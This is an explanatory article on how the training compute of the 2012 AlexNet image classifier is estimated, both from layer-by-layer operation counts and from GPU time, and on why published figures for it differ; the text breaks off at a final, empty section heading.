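# The training compute of AlexNet and its use as a baseline for measuring growth in AI compute

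## What was AlexNet, and how is training compute measured?

AlexNet is a neural network that classifies photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and used it to win the 2012 ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They won by a wide margin, and within a year or two much of the computer vision field had switched to neural networks.

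Researchers who study how fast AI is growing often use the amount of arithmetic that went into training AlexNet as their baseline. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known analysis of this kind, starts its trend line with AlexNet. How reliable such a trend line is depends partly on what is known about AlexNet's training run and partly on the units used to measure training.

### The network and its training run

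The three researchers described their work in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The contest ranked entries by "top-5 error", the share of test images whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto entry scored 15.3%, and the runner-up 26.2%. The winning score came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single network of the kind people now call AlexNet had an error of about 18%, and the published training time is for one such network.

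That network has 60 million parameters, the numbers (mostly connection weights) adjusted during training, spread across eight layers. The first five layers are convolutional, which means each slides a set of small filters across the image. The last three are fully connected, so every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The researchers trained the network on 1.2 million labelled photographs and went through the whole set roughly 90 times, so it processed about 108 million images, counting repeats.

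Training AlexNet took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia sold these cards for video games, but graphics processors (GPUs) also suit neural networks because they carry out many small calculations at once. According to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, one GTX 580 was about eight times as fast as a quad-core processor of the period. The network did not fit into one card's memory, so each card held half of the filters, and the two exchanged data only at certain layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to wait, and they expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve their results.

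Two of their design choices also affected how much compute training needed, in opposite directions. The first was a simple activation function, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a test, a smaller network with this function reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older S-shaped function. The second was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each step to keep the network from merely memorizing its examples. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. AlexNet's training compute therefore reflects the particular method used and was not the minimum the task required, even in 2012.

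The researchers did not publish a count of the operations used to train AlexNet. Their paper gives the hardware, the number of days, the number of images and the layer sizes, and the 2017 reprint in *Communications of the ACM* does not add a count. Every figure for AlexNet's training compute, including the usual one of about 4.7 × 10^17 operations, is therefore a later estimate. The inputs are also slightly uncertain, because the abstract on the conference's website gives 1.3 million images and the paper itself gives 1.2 million. That difference would shift an estimate by about 8%, which is minor next to the other uncertainties.

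### What the operations are

Progress in AI is driven by algorithms, data and compute. As OpenAI argued, compute is the easiest of the three to quantify, and in many areas more of it has led fairly predictably to better performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's research service, explains that regulators have further reason to track compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins and it rises with cost.

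Training repeats a short cycle many times. In the forward pass, an image enters the first layer as a grid of numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the result on, and the last layer produces 1,000 probabilities, one for each category. The backward pass starts from the gap between those probabilities and the correct label, then works back through the layers to compute how a small change in each weight would change the error. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For AlexNet, it did this after every batch of 128 images, or about 840,000 times in total.

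The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that maintains data on the training of AI models, explains why. For each layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is needed to do the same for the layer before. Each calculation takes roughly as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass. The ratio is not exact, because the first layer has no layer before it and can skip the second calculation. Each training example therefore takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone.

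Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. A FLOP count is an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed. Published sources use "FLOPS" for both, so readers usually have to work out from context which is meant. In a single appendix, OpenAI used "TFLOPS" for the speed of a graphics card and "GFLOPS" for the amount of arithmetic that one image requires.

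Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-adds, in which a unit multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Epoch AI counts each multiply-add as two FLOP, as OpenAI did in 2018 and as manufacturers do when they state a chip's top speed. Some measuring software counts it as one operation because chips can execute it as a single instruction. Mixing the two conventions causes an error of a factor of two.

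Two of AlexNet's layers show how this counting works. The first layer has 96 filters. Each covers a patch of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the filters have about 35,000 in total. The layer applies every filter at 55 × 55 positions across the image, which takes about 105 million multiply-adds, or 210 million FLOP, in a single forward pass. Near the end of the network, a fully connected layer links 4,096 units to 4,096 others. It has 16.8 million weights and uses each once per image, which takes 16.8 million multiply-adds. This layer has nearly 500 times as many weights as the first but needs about a sixth as many multiply-adds.

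A popular shortcut is to estimate training compute from the number of parameters. For language models, Erben and colleagues recommend multiplying the parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six, which covers two FLOP per parameter for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. They also warn that the rule does not fit convolutional networks, which use the same parameters repeatedly. With AlexNet's 60 million parameters and 108 million images, the shortcut gives 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP, about a twelfth of the usual estimate. A sound estimate has to be based on the network's layers or the training hardware.

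### From operations to machine time

Counts of this size are awkward to read, so OpenAI used the petaflop/s-day (pfs-day), the number of operations a machine performs in one day at 10^15 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one pfs-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Although the name looks like a speed, a pfs-day is an amount of computation, just as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy (the comparison is OpenAI's). Many writers round it to 10^20, which is about 16% too high. The error is negligible on a chart spanning many powers of ten, but it can cause small disagreements between figures that come from the same calculation.

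Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider takes on extra duties. That threshold is roughly 116,000 pfs-days (10^25 divided by 8.64 × 10^19, the number of FLOP in one pfs-day). A machine running at a steady petaflop per second would need about 317 years to do that much work, and about eight minutes to complete AlexNet's training run.

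The GPU-day, one GPU running for one day, is a cruder measure. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five to six days, or 10 to 12 GPU-days, and this measure is the closest to what the researchers reported. But GPU-days from 2012 and the 2020s should not be plotted on the same axis, because the unit does not account for which GPU was used. The GTX 580, used for AlexNet, had a top speed of about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Erben and colleagues give a figure close to 10^15 for the Nvidia H100, a chip common in recent large training runs. That is more than 600 times as high, though part of the gap exists because the H100 figure assumes a shorter and less precise number format.

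Converting GPU-days into FLOP requires the chip's theoretical top speed and its utilization, which is the share of that speed a training run actually achieves. Utilization is always below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. A chip with a top speed of 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s running at 50% utilization does 0.8 × 10^12 useful operations each second.

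Utilization is also the most uncertain number in these estimates. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs, based on its own experience. Epoch AI measured between 30% and 75% for various convolutional networks on single GPUs, and it suggests 40% as a default for models other than large language models. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% for language models. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported no utilization for AlexNet, so an estimate based on its GPU-days is subject to this uncertainty, and the top of Epoch AI's measured range is two and a half times the bottom. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the network's design when enough details are available, and to use machine time as a check.

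"Training compute" normally means the computation used in the final training run alone. Researchers also train trial versions while they look for a design that works, but they seldom report how much compute those runs used, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out.

### Doubling time

Growth in training compute is fast enough that analysts mostly express it as a doubling time, the time in which a quantity growing at a steady exponential rate doubles. For two systems released at different dates, the formula is:

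doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(later compute ÷ earlier compute)

The base-2 logarithm of the growth factor is the number of doublings. If compute rises 1,000-fold in five years, it doubles about ten times, since 2^10 is 1,024. Ten doublings in sixty months is one every six months, or a fourfold increase every year.

The formula also shows roughly how much the baseline matters. If the earlier system in this example used twice as much compute as estimated, the rise is 500-fold, or about nine doublings, and the doubling time goes from 6 months to 6.7. Doubling the baseline removes one doubling however large the total rise is, so the error matters less for a long trend than for a short one. The choice of date affects the doubling time more directly. If the same 1,000-fold rise had taken six years, the doubling time would be 7.2 months.

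With more than two systems, analysts usually plot the logarithm of compute against release date, fit a straight line and calculate the doubling time from its slope. OpenAI did this in 2018. A fitted line depends less on the first system than the two-system formula does, but points at either end still affect the slope more than points in the middle, and AlexNet is the earliest point in OpenAI's original chart.

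## How many operations did it take to train AlexNet?

Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. That figure comes from counting the operations each layer performs on one image and multiplying the total by the number of images the network processed. A second estimate, based on the speed of the two graphics cards and the number of days they ran, is about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

Both methods are standard. For its 2018 chart, OpenAI counted operations wherever a paper described the network fully enough, and used GPU time for a sizeable minority of systems. When it could, it did both calculations to check that they agreed, and it confirmed most of the figures with the systems' authors. It aimed to be right within a factor of two to three. Epoch AI follows a similar procedure for its model database. *Estimation*, the database's documentation, labels a value "Confident" if researchers can work it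 out without making assumptions. The label means there is a 90% chance that the value is within a factor of three of the truth. AlexNet's operation count should qualify, since Krizhevsky and colleagues published every input needed to calculate it.

### The count for one image

The number of multiply-adds in a convolutional layer is the number of weights in one filter, times the number of filters, times the number of positions where the layer applies them. In AlexNet's second layer, each filter covers a patch of 5 × 5 points in 48 channels (a channel is the grid of outputs from one filter in the previous layer), so it has 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 weights. The layer's 256 filters have 307,200 weights in all. Krizhevsky and colleagues report 186,624 units in this layer, which is 729 per filter, or a grid of 27 × 27 positions. The layer therefore performs 307,200 × 729 = 223,948,800 multiply-adds per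 image.

A fully connected layer uses each weight once per image, so its number of multiply-adds equals its number of weights. The same arithmetic for all eight layers gives the following counts, in millions of multiply-adds per image. The last column shows what each layer would need if the researchers had not split the network between two cards.

| Layer | Weights per filter or unit | Filters or units | Positions | Multiply-adds (millions) | Without the split (millions) |
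|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 105.4 | 105.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 223.9 | 447.9 |
| Convolutional 3 | 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 149.5 | 149.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 112.1 | 224.3 |
| Convolutional 5 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 74.8 | 149.5 |
| Fully connected 1 | 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 | 4,096 | 1 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
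| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Total | | | | 724.4 | 1,135.3 |

The survey *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the same total: 666 million multiply-adds in the convolutional layers and 58.6 million in the fully connected ones. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) lists 1.5 billion FLOP for AlexNet, which is the same count at two FLOP per multiply-add.

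The parameter count is another check on the layer shapes. The weights in the table, plus one extra constant (a "bias") for each filter or unit, total 60,965,224. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) reports the same number for a downloadable copy of the trained network, and it is consistent with the 60 million in the original paper. The convolutional layers contain under 4% of those parameters but account for 92% of the arithmetic.

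The split between the cards lowers the count because it removes connections. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, each filter takes input only from channels on its own card. A second-layer filter therefore covers 48 of the first layer's 96 channels and has 1,200 weights instead of 2,400. This halves the multiply-adds in those three layers. The third layer and the fully connected layers take input from both cards, so the split saves nothing there. Using the same number and size of filters but ignoring the split would give about 1,135 million multiply-adds, which is 57% too many.

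The original description of the first layer is slightly inconsistent, but this hardly affects the estimate. Krizhevsky and colleagues give the input as 224 × 224 pixels, with filters 11 pixels wide that move four pixels at a time. Without extra pixels at the border, a filter fits at 54 positions along each side, with one pixel left over. An input 227 pixels wide gives exactly 55 positions, since (227 − 11) ÷ 4 + 1 = 55, and *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* uses 227. The original paper also gives the first layer 253,440 units, or 2,640 per filter, but a 55 × 55 grid has 3,025 positions. If 2,640 were right, the layer would need 92 million multiply-adds and the total would fall by less than 2%.

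A misprint in Epoch AI's documentation can cause a more serious error. Its general formula for a convolutional layer squares the height and width of the image and leaves out the size of the filter. For AlexNet's first layer, this would give a count more than 400 times too high. Epoch AI's earlier guide to estimating training compute has the correct formula in its table but makes the same mistake in a worked example.

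### From one image to the whole training run

AlexNet's training compute is the number of multiply-adds in one forward pass on one image, multiplied by two FLOP per multiply-add, by three to cover both the forward and backward passes, by 1.2 million images, and by 90 passes through the data.

724.4 million × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 = 4.69 × 10^17 FLOP

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives 0.0054 pfs-days. Each image costs about 1.4 billion FLOP in the forward pass and 4.3 billion altogether.

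OpenAI's published calculation has the same structure but uses 0.75 billion instead of the 0.724 billion given by the layer count. OpenAI labels this number "GFLOPS", but the later factor of two shows that it means multiply-adds. With 0.75 billion, the product is 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0056 pfs-days. OpenAI's stated result of 470 × 10^15 operations, or 0.0054 pfs-days, matches 0.724 billion instead. Presumably OpenAI computed with the more exact number and rounded it when writing out the formula, so the stated result is the one to use.

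The factor of three counts the backward pass as twice the forward pass because the backward pass makes two calculations for each layer, but the first layer needs only one of them. Epoch AI checked this on small test networks with software that counts operations, and found as many backward as forward operations in the first layer and twice as many in the later ones. The researchers had to correct for faults in the software and did not rule out a mistake. For AlexNet, the usual formula gives 2,173 million multiply-adds per image, which includes 105 million that the first layer can skip. Leaving them out lowers the estimate by about 5%, to 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. The correction would be smaller in a deeper network, because AlexNet's first layer does an unusually large share of the work.

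Timings also support the factor of three. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (2014) reports how long AlexNet's convolutional layers took on an Nvidia K40, a later graphics card. With cuda-convnet2, a successor to the software Krizhevsky wrote for AlexNet, the forward pass took 99 milliseconds. The two calculations of the backward pass took 105 and 103 milliseconds, so the two passes together took 3.1 times as long as the forward pass alone. Equal times don't prove equal numbers of operations, since one step might run more efficiently than another, but a ratio far from three would have been a reason to doubt the factor.

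The count leaves out several small operations in the training run. After the first layer, a normalization step scales each output according to the outputs of neighbouring filters, and a pooling step keeps the largest value in each small patch. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* puts the normalization at 12 million FLOP per image and the pooling at 0.3 million. The second layer also has a normalization step, with about two-thirds as many values to process. If it takes the same number of operations per value, the two normalization steps would add roughly 20 million FLOP to a forward pass of 1.4 billion, or about 1.4%.

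Updating the weights takes even fewer operations, because it happens only once for each batch of 128 images. The simplest update rule takes two FLOP per parameter, or about one million FLOP per image. AlexNet used a slightly more elaborate rule, but even at the 18 FLOP per parameter that Epoch AI gives for Adam, a popular modern rule, updates would add only 0.2% to the total.

Dropout does not require a large correction, even though it switches off half the units in two of the layers. Epoch AI explains that common implementations multiply the outputs of those units by zero, so the GPU still does the arithmetic. Software that skipped the inactive units would save less than 5% of AlexNet's multiply-adds, because dropout applies only to fully connected layers, which account for a small share of the operations.

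The count also assumes that the software computes every convolution directly, as Krizhevsky's did. Other algorithms get the same result with fewer multiplications. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* describes software that uses one based on Fourier transforms. It ran some test layers faster than a direct method could have run them even at the K40 GPU's peak speed. Training AlexNet with such software would take fewer operations than the count gives, but analysts would normally assign the run the same training compute because they count from the network's design.

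These corrections are small and partly cancel out. The estimate of 4.7 × 10^17 is probably within about 10% of the true count for a single training run as the paper describes it. It excludes experiments before that run and the other networks in the contest entry.

### The estimate from GPU time

The GPU-time method multiplies the number of cards by the peak speed of each card, the training time and the utilization, and it requires no knowledge of the network.

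The GTX 580 had 512 processing units running at 1.544 billion cycles per second, and each could complete one multiply-add, or two FLOP, per cycle. Its peak speed was therefore 1.581 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which matches the hardware listing *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011). This is the speed for 32-bit numbers, the format Epoch AI recommends assuming for most work before 2019. Assuming 64-bit numbers instead would cause a large error, because hardware typical of 2012 was about eight times slower with them.

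For the training time, OpenAI took the midpoint of "between five and six days", so the run used 11 GPU-days. At peak speed, two cards could have performed 1.50 × 10^18 FLOP in that time. OpenAI then applied its usual assumption of 33% utilization:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.33 = 4.96 × 10^17 FLOP

This is 0.0057 pfs-days. OpenAI gives 0.0058 because it rounded to 5.0 × 10^17 operations before converting. The estimate is 4.5 × 10^17 operations for five days of training and 5.4 × 10^17 for six.

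The estimate depends more on utilization than on training time. At Epoch AI's default utilization of 40%, 5.5 days of training gives 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP. The 30% to 75% range that Epoch AI measured gives 4.5 × 10^17 to 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

Utilization is hard to guess mainly because of memory. Each multiply-add takes four memory accesses, three to read a weight, an input and the running total, and one to write the result. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* calculates that AlexNet's forward pass would need nearly 3 billion accesses to main memory if the chip had no faster memory of its own to hold these numbers. According to the hardware listing, a GTX 580 could move about 192 gigabytes, or 48 billion 32-bit numbers, to and from main memory per second. At four accesses each, that is enough for 12 billion multiply-adds per second, or 1.5% of what the card's processing units could handle.

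To do better, software has to reuse numbers while they are still in the chip's small, fast memory. Convolutional layers allow a lot of reuse because they apply the same weights at hundreds of positions. The same survey finds that ideal reuse could cut the 3 billion accesses to 61 million. A training run's utilization therefore depends heavily on how well its code is written, so it can't be determined from a hardware specification alone.

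The GPU-time method gives an upper bound without any assumption about utilization. Two cards running at peak speed for six days could have performed at most 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, so any higher estimate of the operations they actually performed must be wrong.

### How strong a check is the agreement?

The two estimates seem to agree closely, differing by about 6%, even though they use different inputs. The operation count is based on the network's architecture and the number of images, while the GPU-time estimate is based on which GPUs were used and for how long.

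But the GPU-time estimate assumes 33% utilization, and how closely the two methods match depends on that assumption. A better comparison leaves out the 33% and calculates the utilization implied by the operation count. Dividing 4.69 × 10^17 by the peak capacity of 1.50 × 10^18 gives about 31%, or 34% if training took five days and 29% if it took six. This result supports the operation count if 31% is plausible for a well-written program in 2012 and a wrong count would have given an implausible figure.

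The next table shows the utilization that several mistaken counts would have implied, with 5.5 days of training.

| Way of counting | Total FLOP | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters × images × 6 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 3% |
| Forward pass only | 1.6 × 10^17 | 10% |
| One FLOP per multiply-add | 2.3 × 10^17 | 16% |
| Layer count as derived above | 4.7 × 10^17 | 31% |
| Ignoring the split between cards | 7.4 × 10^17 | 49% |
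| Doubling for multiply-adds twice | 9.4 × 10^17 | 63% |

The comparison clearly exposes the error in the parameter shortcut, since 3% would be a strange result for code described as highly optimized. Counting only the forward pass would also give a suspicious figure. But the comparison could not have revealed a failure to account for the split, because 49% would have seemed reasonable. Even 63% falls within Epoch AI's measured range. The agreement is good evidence that the estimate has the right order of magnitude, but weak evidence against an error of a factor of two.

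Measurements from soon after AlexNet narrow the plausible range a little. *cuDNN* (2014), which describes Nvidia's library of neural network routines, reports that convolutions ran at 23% to 35% of peak speed on a K40 and 30% to 51% on a GTX 980. These cards were one and two generations newer than the GTX 580, respectively, and the tests timed only convolutions, not full training runs. Still, the results suggest that 31% was ordinary for the period and that 63% would have been exceptional.

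OpenAI's other calculations show how much utilization can vary. For VGG, an image network from 2014, dividing OpenAI's operation count by peak capacity gives 32%, almost exactly the assumed value. The same division gives about 24% for Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks to find good designs, and about 61% for the speech recognition system Deep Speech 2, for which OpenAI assumed 50%. AlexNet's two estimates therefore agree more closely than one should usually expect from this method. When Epoch AI compared the methods on a few models, the results differed by up to a factor of 1.7.

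A second training run on different hardware gives a similar answer. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* reports that a version of AlexNet in the software package Caffe took 75 hours to train on one Nvidia Titan X, or 3.1 GPU-days, compared with 11 on the GTX 580s. OpenAI put the Titan X's peak speed at 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the card could have performed at most 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP in that time. At 33% utilization, it would have performed 5.3 × 10^17. If this version also went through the data 90 times, which the paper does not specify, counting operations layer by layer implies 29% utilization.

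The Titan X result makes it less likely that the original "five to six days" was misleading, for example because the cards were idle for much of that time. It does not test the operation count, because an error in the count would change the implied utilization of both runs by the same factor. Better evidence for the count is that the layer shapes reproduce the number of parameters exactly and that other researchers' tables contain the same totals.

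A direct test would be to run the original program and record the operations as the graphics card performs them. The Computer History Museum published AlexNet's source code in March 2025 (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). The weak point of this test is the software that counts the operations. Epoch AI found that many tools count a forward pass correctly, but the one it preferred for backward passes missed some operations and counted others twice.

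## What does the estimate leave out, and why do published figures differ?

The estimate of 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP covers training one network once. The seven-network contest entry and the trial runs before it took far more compute, so "the compute used to train AlexNet" could reasonably refer to amounts that differ by a factor of ten or more. Even for a single network, published figures range from 2.7 × 10^17 to about 10^18 FLOP.

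### The seven-network entry

Averaging the predictions of several networks usually gives better results than using one, because the networks make partly different mistakes. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 18.2% for one network on the 2012 contest's validation images. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks lowered the error to 16.4%.

The team also trained two networks on the full fall 2011 release of ImageNet, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. It then fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on the contest's 1,000 categories. One of these networks had an error of 16.6% on its own, and combining both with the other five gave the winning error of 15.3%.

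The official results from ImageNet (2012), the project that ran the contest, also list a second Toronto entry, which used only the supplied training data and had an error rate of 16.422%. Since the five-network average did equally well on validation and test images, a single network would presumably have had an error rate of about 18%, still eight points below the runner-up's 26.2%. That is a good reason to treat the single network as the milestone, even though it was not the winning entry.

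The five networks trained only on contest images took about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP together, if each used as much compute as the published one. The compute for the other two is harder to estimate, but one pass through the full ImageNet collection is easy to estimate. ImageNet's workshop slides list 14,192,122 images in 21,841 categories. With that many categories, the network's last layer needs 89.5 million weights instead of 4.1 million, which raises the computation for one image from 724 million to 810 million multiply-adds.

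810 million × 2 × 3 × 14.19 million = 6.9 × 10^16 FLOP

That is about 15% of the compute used in AlexNet's entire training run. If the team made only one pass with each of the two networks, the entry took at least 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP. But one pass would have been very little training, and seven passes would take as much compute as a standard run. A more realistic lower bound therefore counts each of the seven networks as a standard run, which gives 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.038 pfs-days.

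The true figure could be several times higher. If the team went through the full collection 90 times, as it did with the contest images, the entry took about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP. That many passes seems unlikely, because at AlexNet's training speed each of the two larger runs would have taken more than ten weeks on two GTX 580s.

An exact figure would require the number of passes through the full collection and the length of the fine-tuning, which the paper doesn't give. It also omits the size of a sixth convolutional layer that the team added to these two networks. That layer probably matters least, because it would add about 16 million multiply-adds per image, or 2%, if it resembled the fifth layer and worked on the 6 × 6 grid that remains after pooling.

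Epoch AI includes pretraining, the initial training on a broad dataset, in its main figure for a model and records fine-tuning in a separate column. Under these rules, the main figure for the two larger networks would include their training on the full collection but not their training on the contest's own images. The single published network had no separate pretraining, so the rule does not affect its figure.

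### The runs before the final one

Before a final run, researchers choose the number of layers, the size of the filters, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and other settings called hyperparameters, mostly by trying different values. Hsu's history of the project, which Hinton reviewed and Krizhevsky helped clarify, describes about a year of this work. Krizhevsky kept adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Neither Hsu nor the original paper gives the number of runs.

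The hardware sets a rough ceiling. At 5.5 days per run, one such computer could complete 66 full runs in a year, using a total of 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.36 pfs-days. This assumes the computer ran without a break and the team used no other machines. The second assumption is uncertain because other students of Hinton's were training networks on GPUs by then.

The contest's schedule sets a tighter limit on training runs that used the 2012 data. According to ImageNet's calendar, the organisers released the training images on June 16 and accepted entries until September 30, 106 days later. That was enough time for 19 full runs on one computer, and the five networks trained only on contest images would have taken about a quarter of it. But Krizhevsky and colleagues did most of their experiments on the 2010 contest's images, which they could start much earlier.

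The names of the submitted files, listed on ImageNet's results page, offer another hint. One name contains five labels, such as 131 and 145f, and the other contains seven, with numbers up to 146. The two entries used five and seven networks, so each label probably stands for one network. If the team numbered its networks from 1, it had reached 146 by the deadline.

But 146 full runs would have taken a single computer more than two years. Many of the numbers must refer to smaller jobs, such as short tests or abandoned runs, unless the team used more machines or did not start at 1. The names are too ambiguous to support a count. They also don't quite match the paper, which describes the seven networks as the original five plus two, whereas only four labels appear in both names.

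The abstract on the conference's website is firmer evidence of at least one earlier network. It describes a network with 500,000 units and a top-5 error of 18.9% on the 2010 images, while the published paper reports 650,000 units and an error of 17.0%. The team seems to have trained a smaller version, written it up, and then improved on it before the paper appeared.

Datasets of training compute leave out such runs for later models too. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared how much compute successive networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They counted only final runs and listed this among the main limitations. They point out that the gap between final and total compute changes as methods change. Some inventions make networks less sensitive to their settings, so researchers need fewer trials, while automated searches for better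 designs add a great many.

OpenAI did not apply the rule uniformly either. Its 2018 figure for Neural Architecture Search includes the training of all 12,800 candidate networks, presumably because the search itself was the paper's method. Krizhevsky's manual search served much the same purpose, but the AlexNet figure includes none of it.

### Why published figures differ

OpenAI's second value, 0.0058 pfs-days, is calculated from GPU time and is less certain than its first, 0.0054. The AlexNet team reported five to six days of training in its paper but "about a week" in the description accompanying its contest entry. Seven days at 33% utilization would give 6.3 × 10^17 FLOP, about a quarter more than OpenAI's second value. The paper is the better source because its wording is more precise.

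Epoch AI's figure of 4.7 × 10^17 matches OpenAI's operation count. This is weak confirmation, since both organisations follow the same counting rules and take their inputs from the same paper.

Other writers round the number. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, puts AlexNet at roughly 10^18 FLOP, which is correct to the nearest power of ten but more than twice the usual estimate. The rounding matters little for Liang's comparison with Google's Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model that took nearly 10^26 FLOP, because the two models differ by about eight powers of ten. The rounded figure is too imprecise for a calculation that needs two significant figures.

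Hernandez and Brown's figure is harder to interpret because its unit appears to be wrong. Their appendix lists AlexNet with 90 passes through the data, 0.77 billion operations per image, 1.28 million images per pass and a total of 266.1 "teraflop/s-days". A teraflop/s-day is a thousandth of a pfs-day, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP, so the total as written would be 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, 49 times the usual estimate.

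The unit is wrong. Multiplying the listed inputs, and then multiplying by three to cover the forward and backward passes, gives the printed number in units of 10^15 operations:

90 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 3 = 266.1 × 10^15

The other rows work the same way. For GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, the inputs give 61.4 × 10^15 and the table lists 61.4. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, an online table that accompanies the paper, lists AlexNet at 3.1 teraflop/s-days, or 2.7 × 10^17 operations, which agrees with the corrected reading.

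Hernandez and Brown's figure is 43% below the usual estimate, mainly because they counted each multiply-add as one operation. Doubling their figure to convert it to FLOP gives 5.3 × 10^17, which is 13% more than the usual estimate. About half of that difference comes from their using 1.28 million images instead of 1.2 million, and the rest from their counting 0.77 billion multiply-adds per image instead of 0.724 billion. Both estimates use 90 passes over the images.

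The count per image probably differs because Hernandez and Brown trained a later re-implementation of AlexNet and counted its operations with a software library. Either the layer sizes or the library's counting rules could account for the extra 6%. Their version also started from better initial weights, as far as they knew. Its top-5 accuracy was 79.0%, compared with the 83.0% they list for the original paper, partly because they used a simpler test with only the central part of each image.

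Counting each multiply-add as one operation does not distort the comparison among image networks, because all of them were counted the same way. It does affect comparisons between AlexNet and the translation systems in the online table. The table lists Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system, at 465 teraflop/s-days, five times the 93 that OpenAI had estimated in 2018 from GPU time for one training run. The entry is labeled "Ensemble", meaning a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. The Seq2Seq figure therefore covers several networks and is in FLOP, while the AlexNet figure covers one network and is in multiply-adds.

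The following table puts the published figures into FLOP as their sources state them, without correcting for the counting convention.

| Source | Figure as published | Number of operations | Relative to 4.7 × 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, operation count | 0.0054 pfs-days | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, GPU time | 0.0058 pfs-days | 5.0 × 10^17 | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI | 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1.0 |
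| Hernandez and Brown | 266.1, with the wrong unit | 2.7 × 10^17 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI, online efficiency table | 3.1 teraflop/s-days | 2.7 × 10^17 | 0.6 |
| Liang | roughly 10^18 FLOP | 10^18 | 2.1 |

### How much each choice matters

The next table starts from the usual estimate and changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Result | Relative to the usual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate: one network, 1.2 million images, split layers, two FLOP per multiply-add | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
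| 1.28 million images | 5.0 × 10^17 | 1.07 |
| Layers without the split between cards | 7.4 × 10^17 | 1.57 |
| One operation per multiply-add | 2.3 × 10^17 | 0.5 |
| Five networks | 2.3 × 10^18 | 5 |
| Seven networks, each at the standard cost | 3.3 × 10^18 | 7 |
| Seven networks, two of them with 90 passes through the full collection | 1.5 × 10^19 | 31 |
| One computer training continuously for a year | 3.1 × 10^19 | 66 |

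Some of these choices have a right answer. The original network had split layers, so the figure without the split is correct only for re-implementations that dropped it. The paper rounds the number of images to 1.2 million, and Hernandez and Brown's 1.28 million is probably closer for the 2012 contest. The usual estimate may therefore be a few percent too low, which would roughly cancel the 5% it overcounts in the first layer's backward pass.

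How many networks to count depends on the purpose of the estimate. The single-network figure is the natural choice for the compute behind a design that other researchers could copy, and the seven-network figure is better for the compute used to reach the 15.3% error rate. Comparing a single AlexNet with a later system's full ensemble, or the reverse, would mix these two measures.

### The stated error margins

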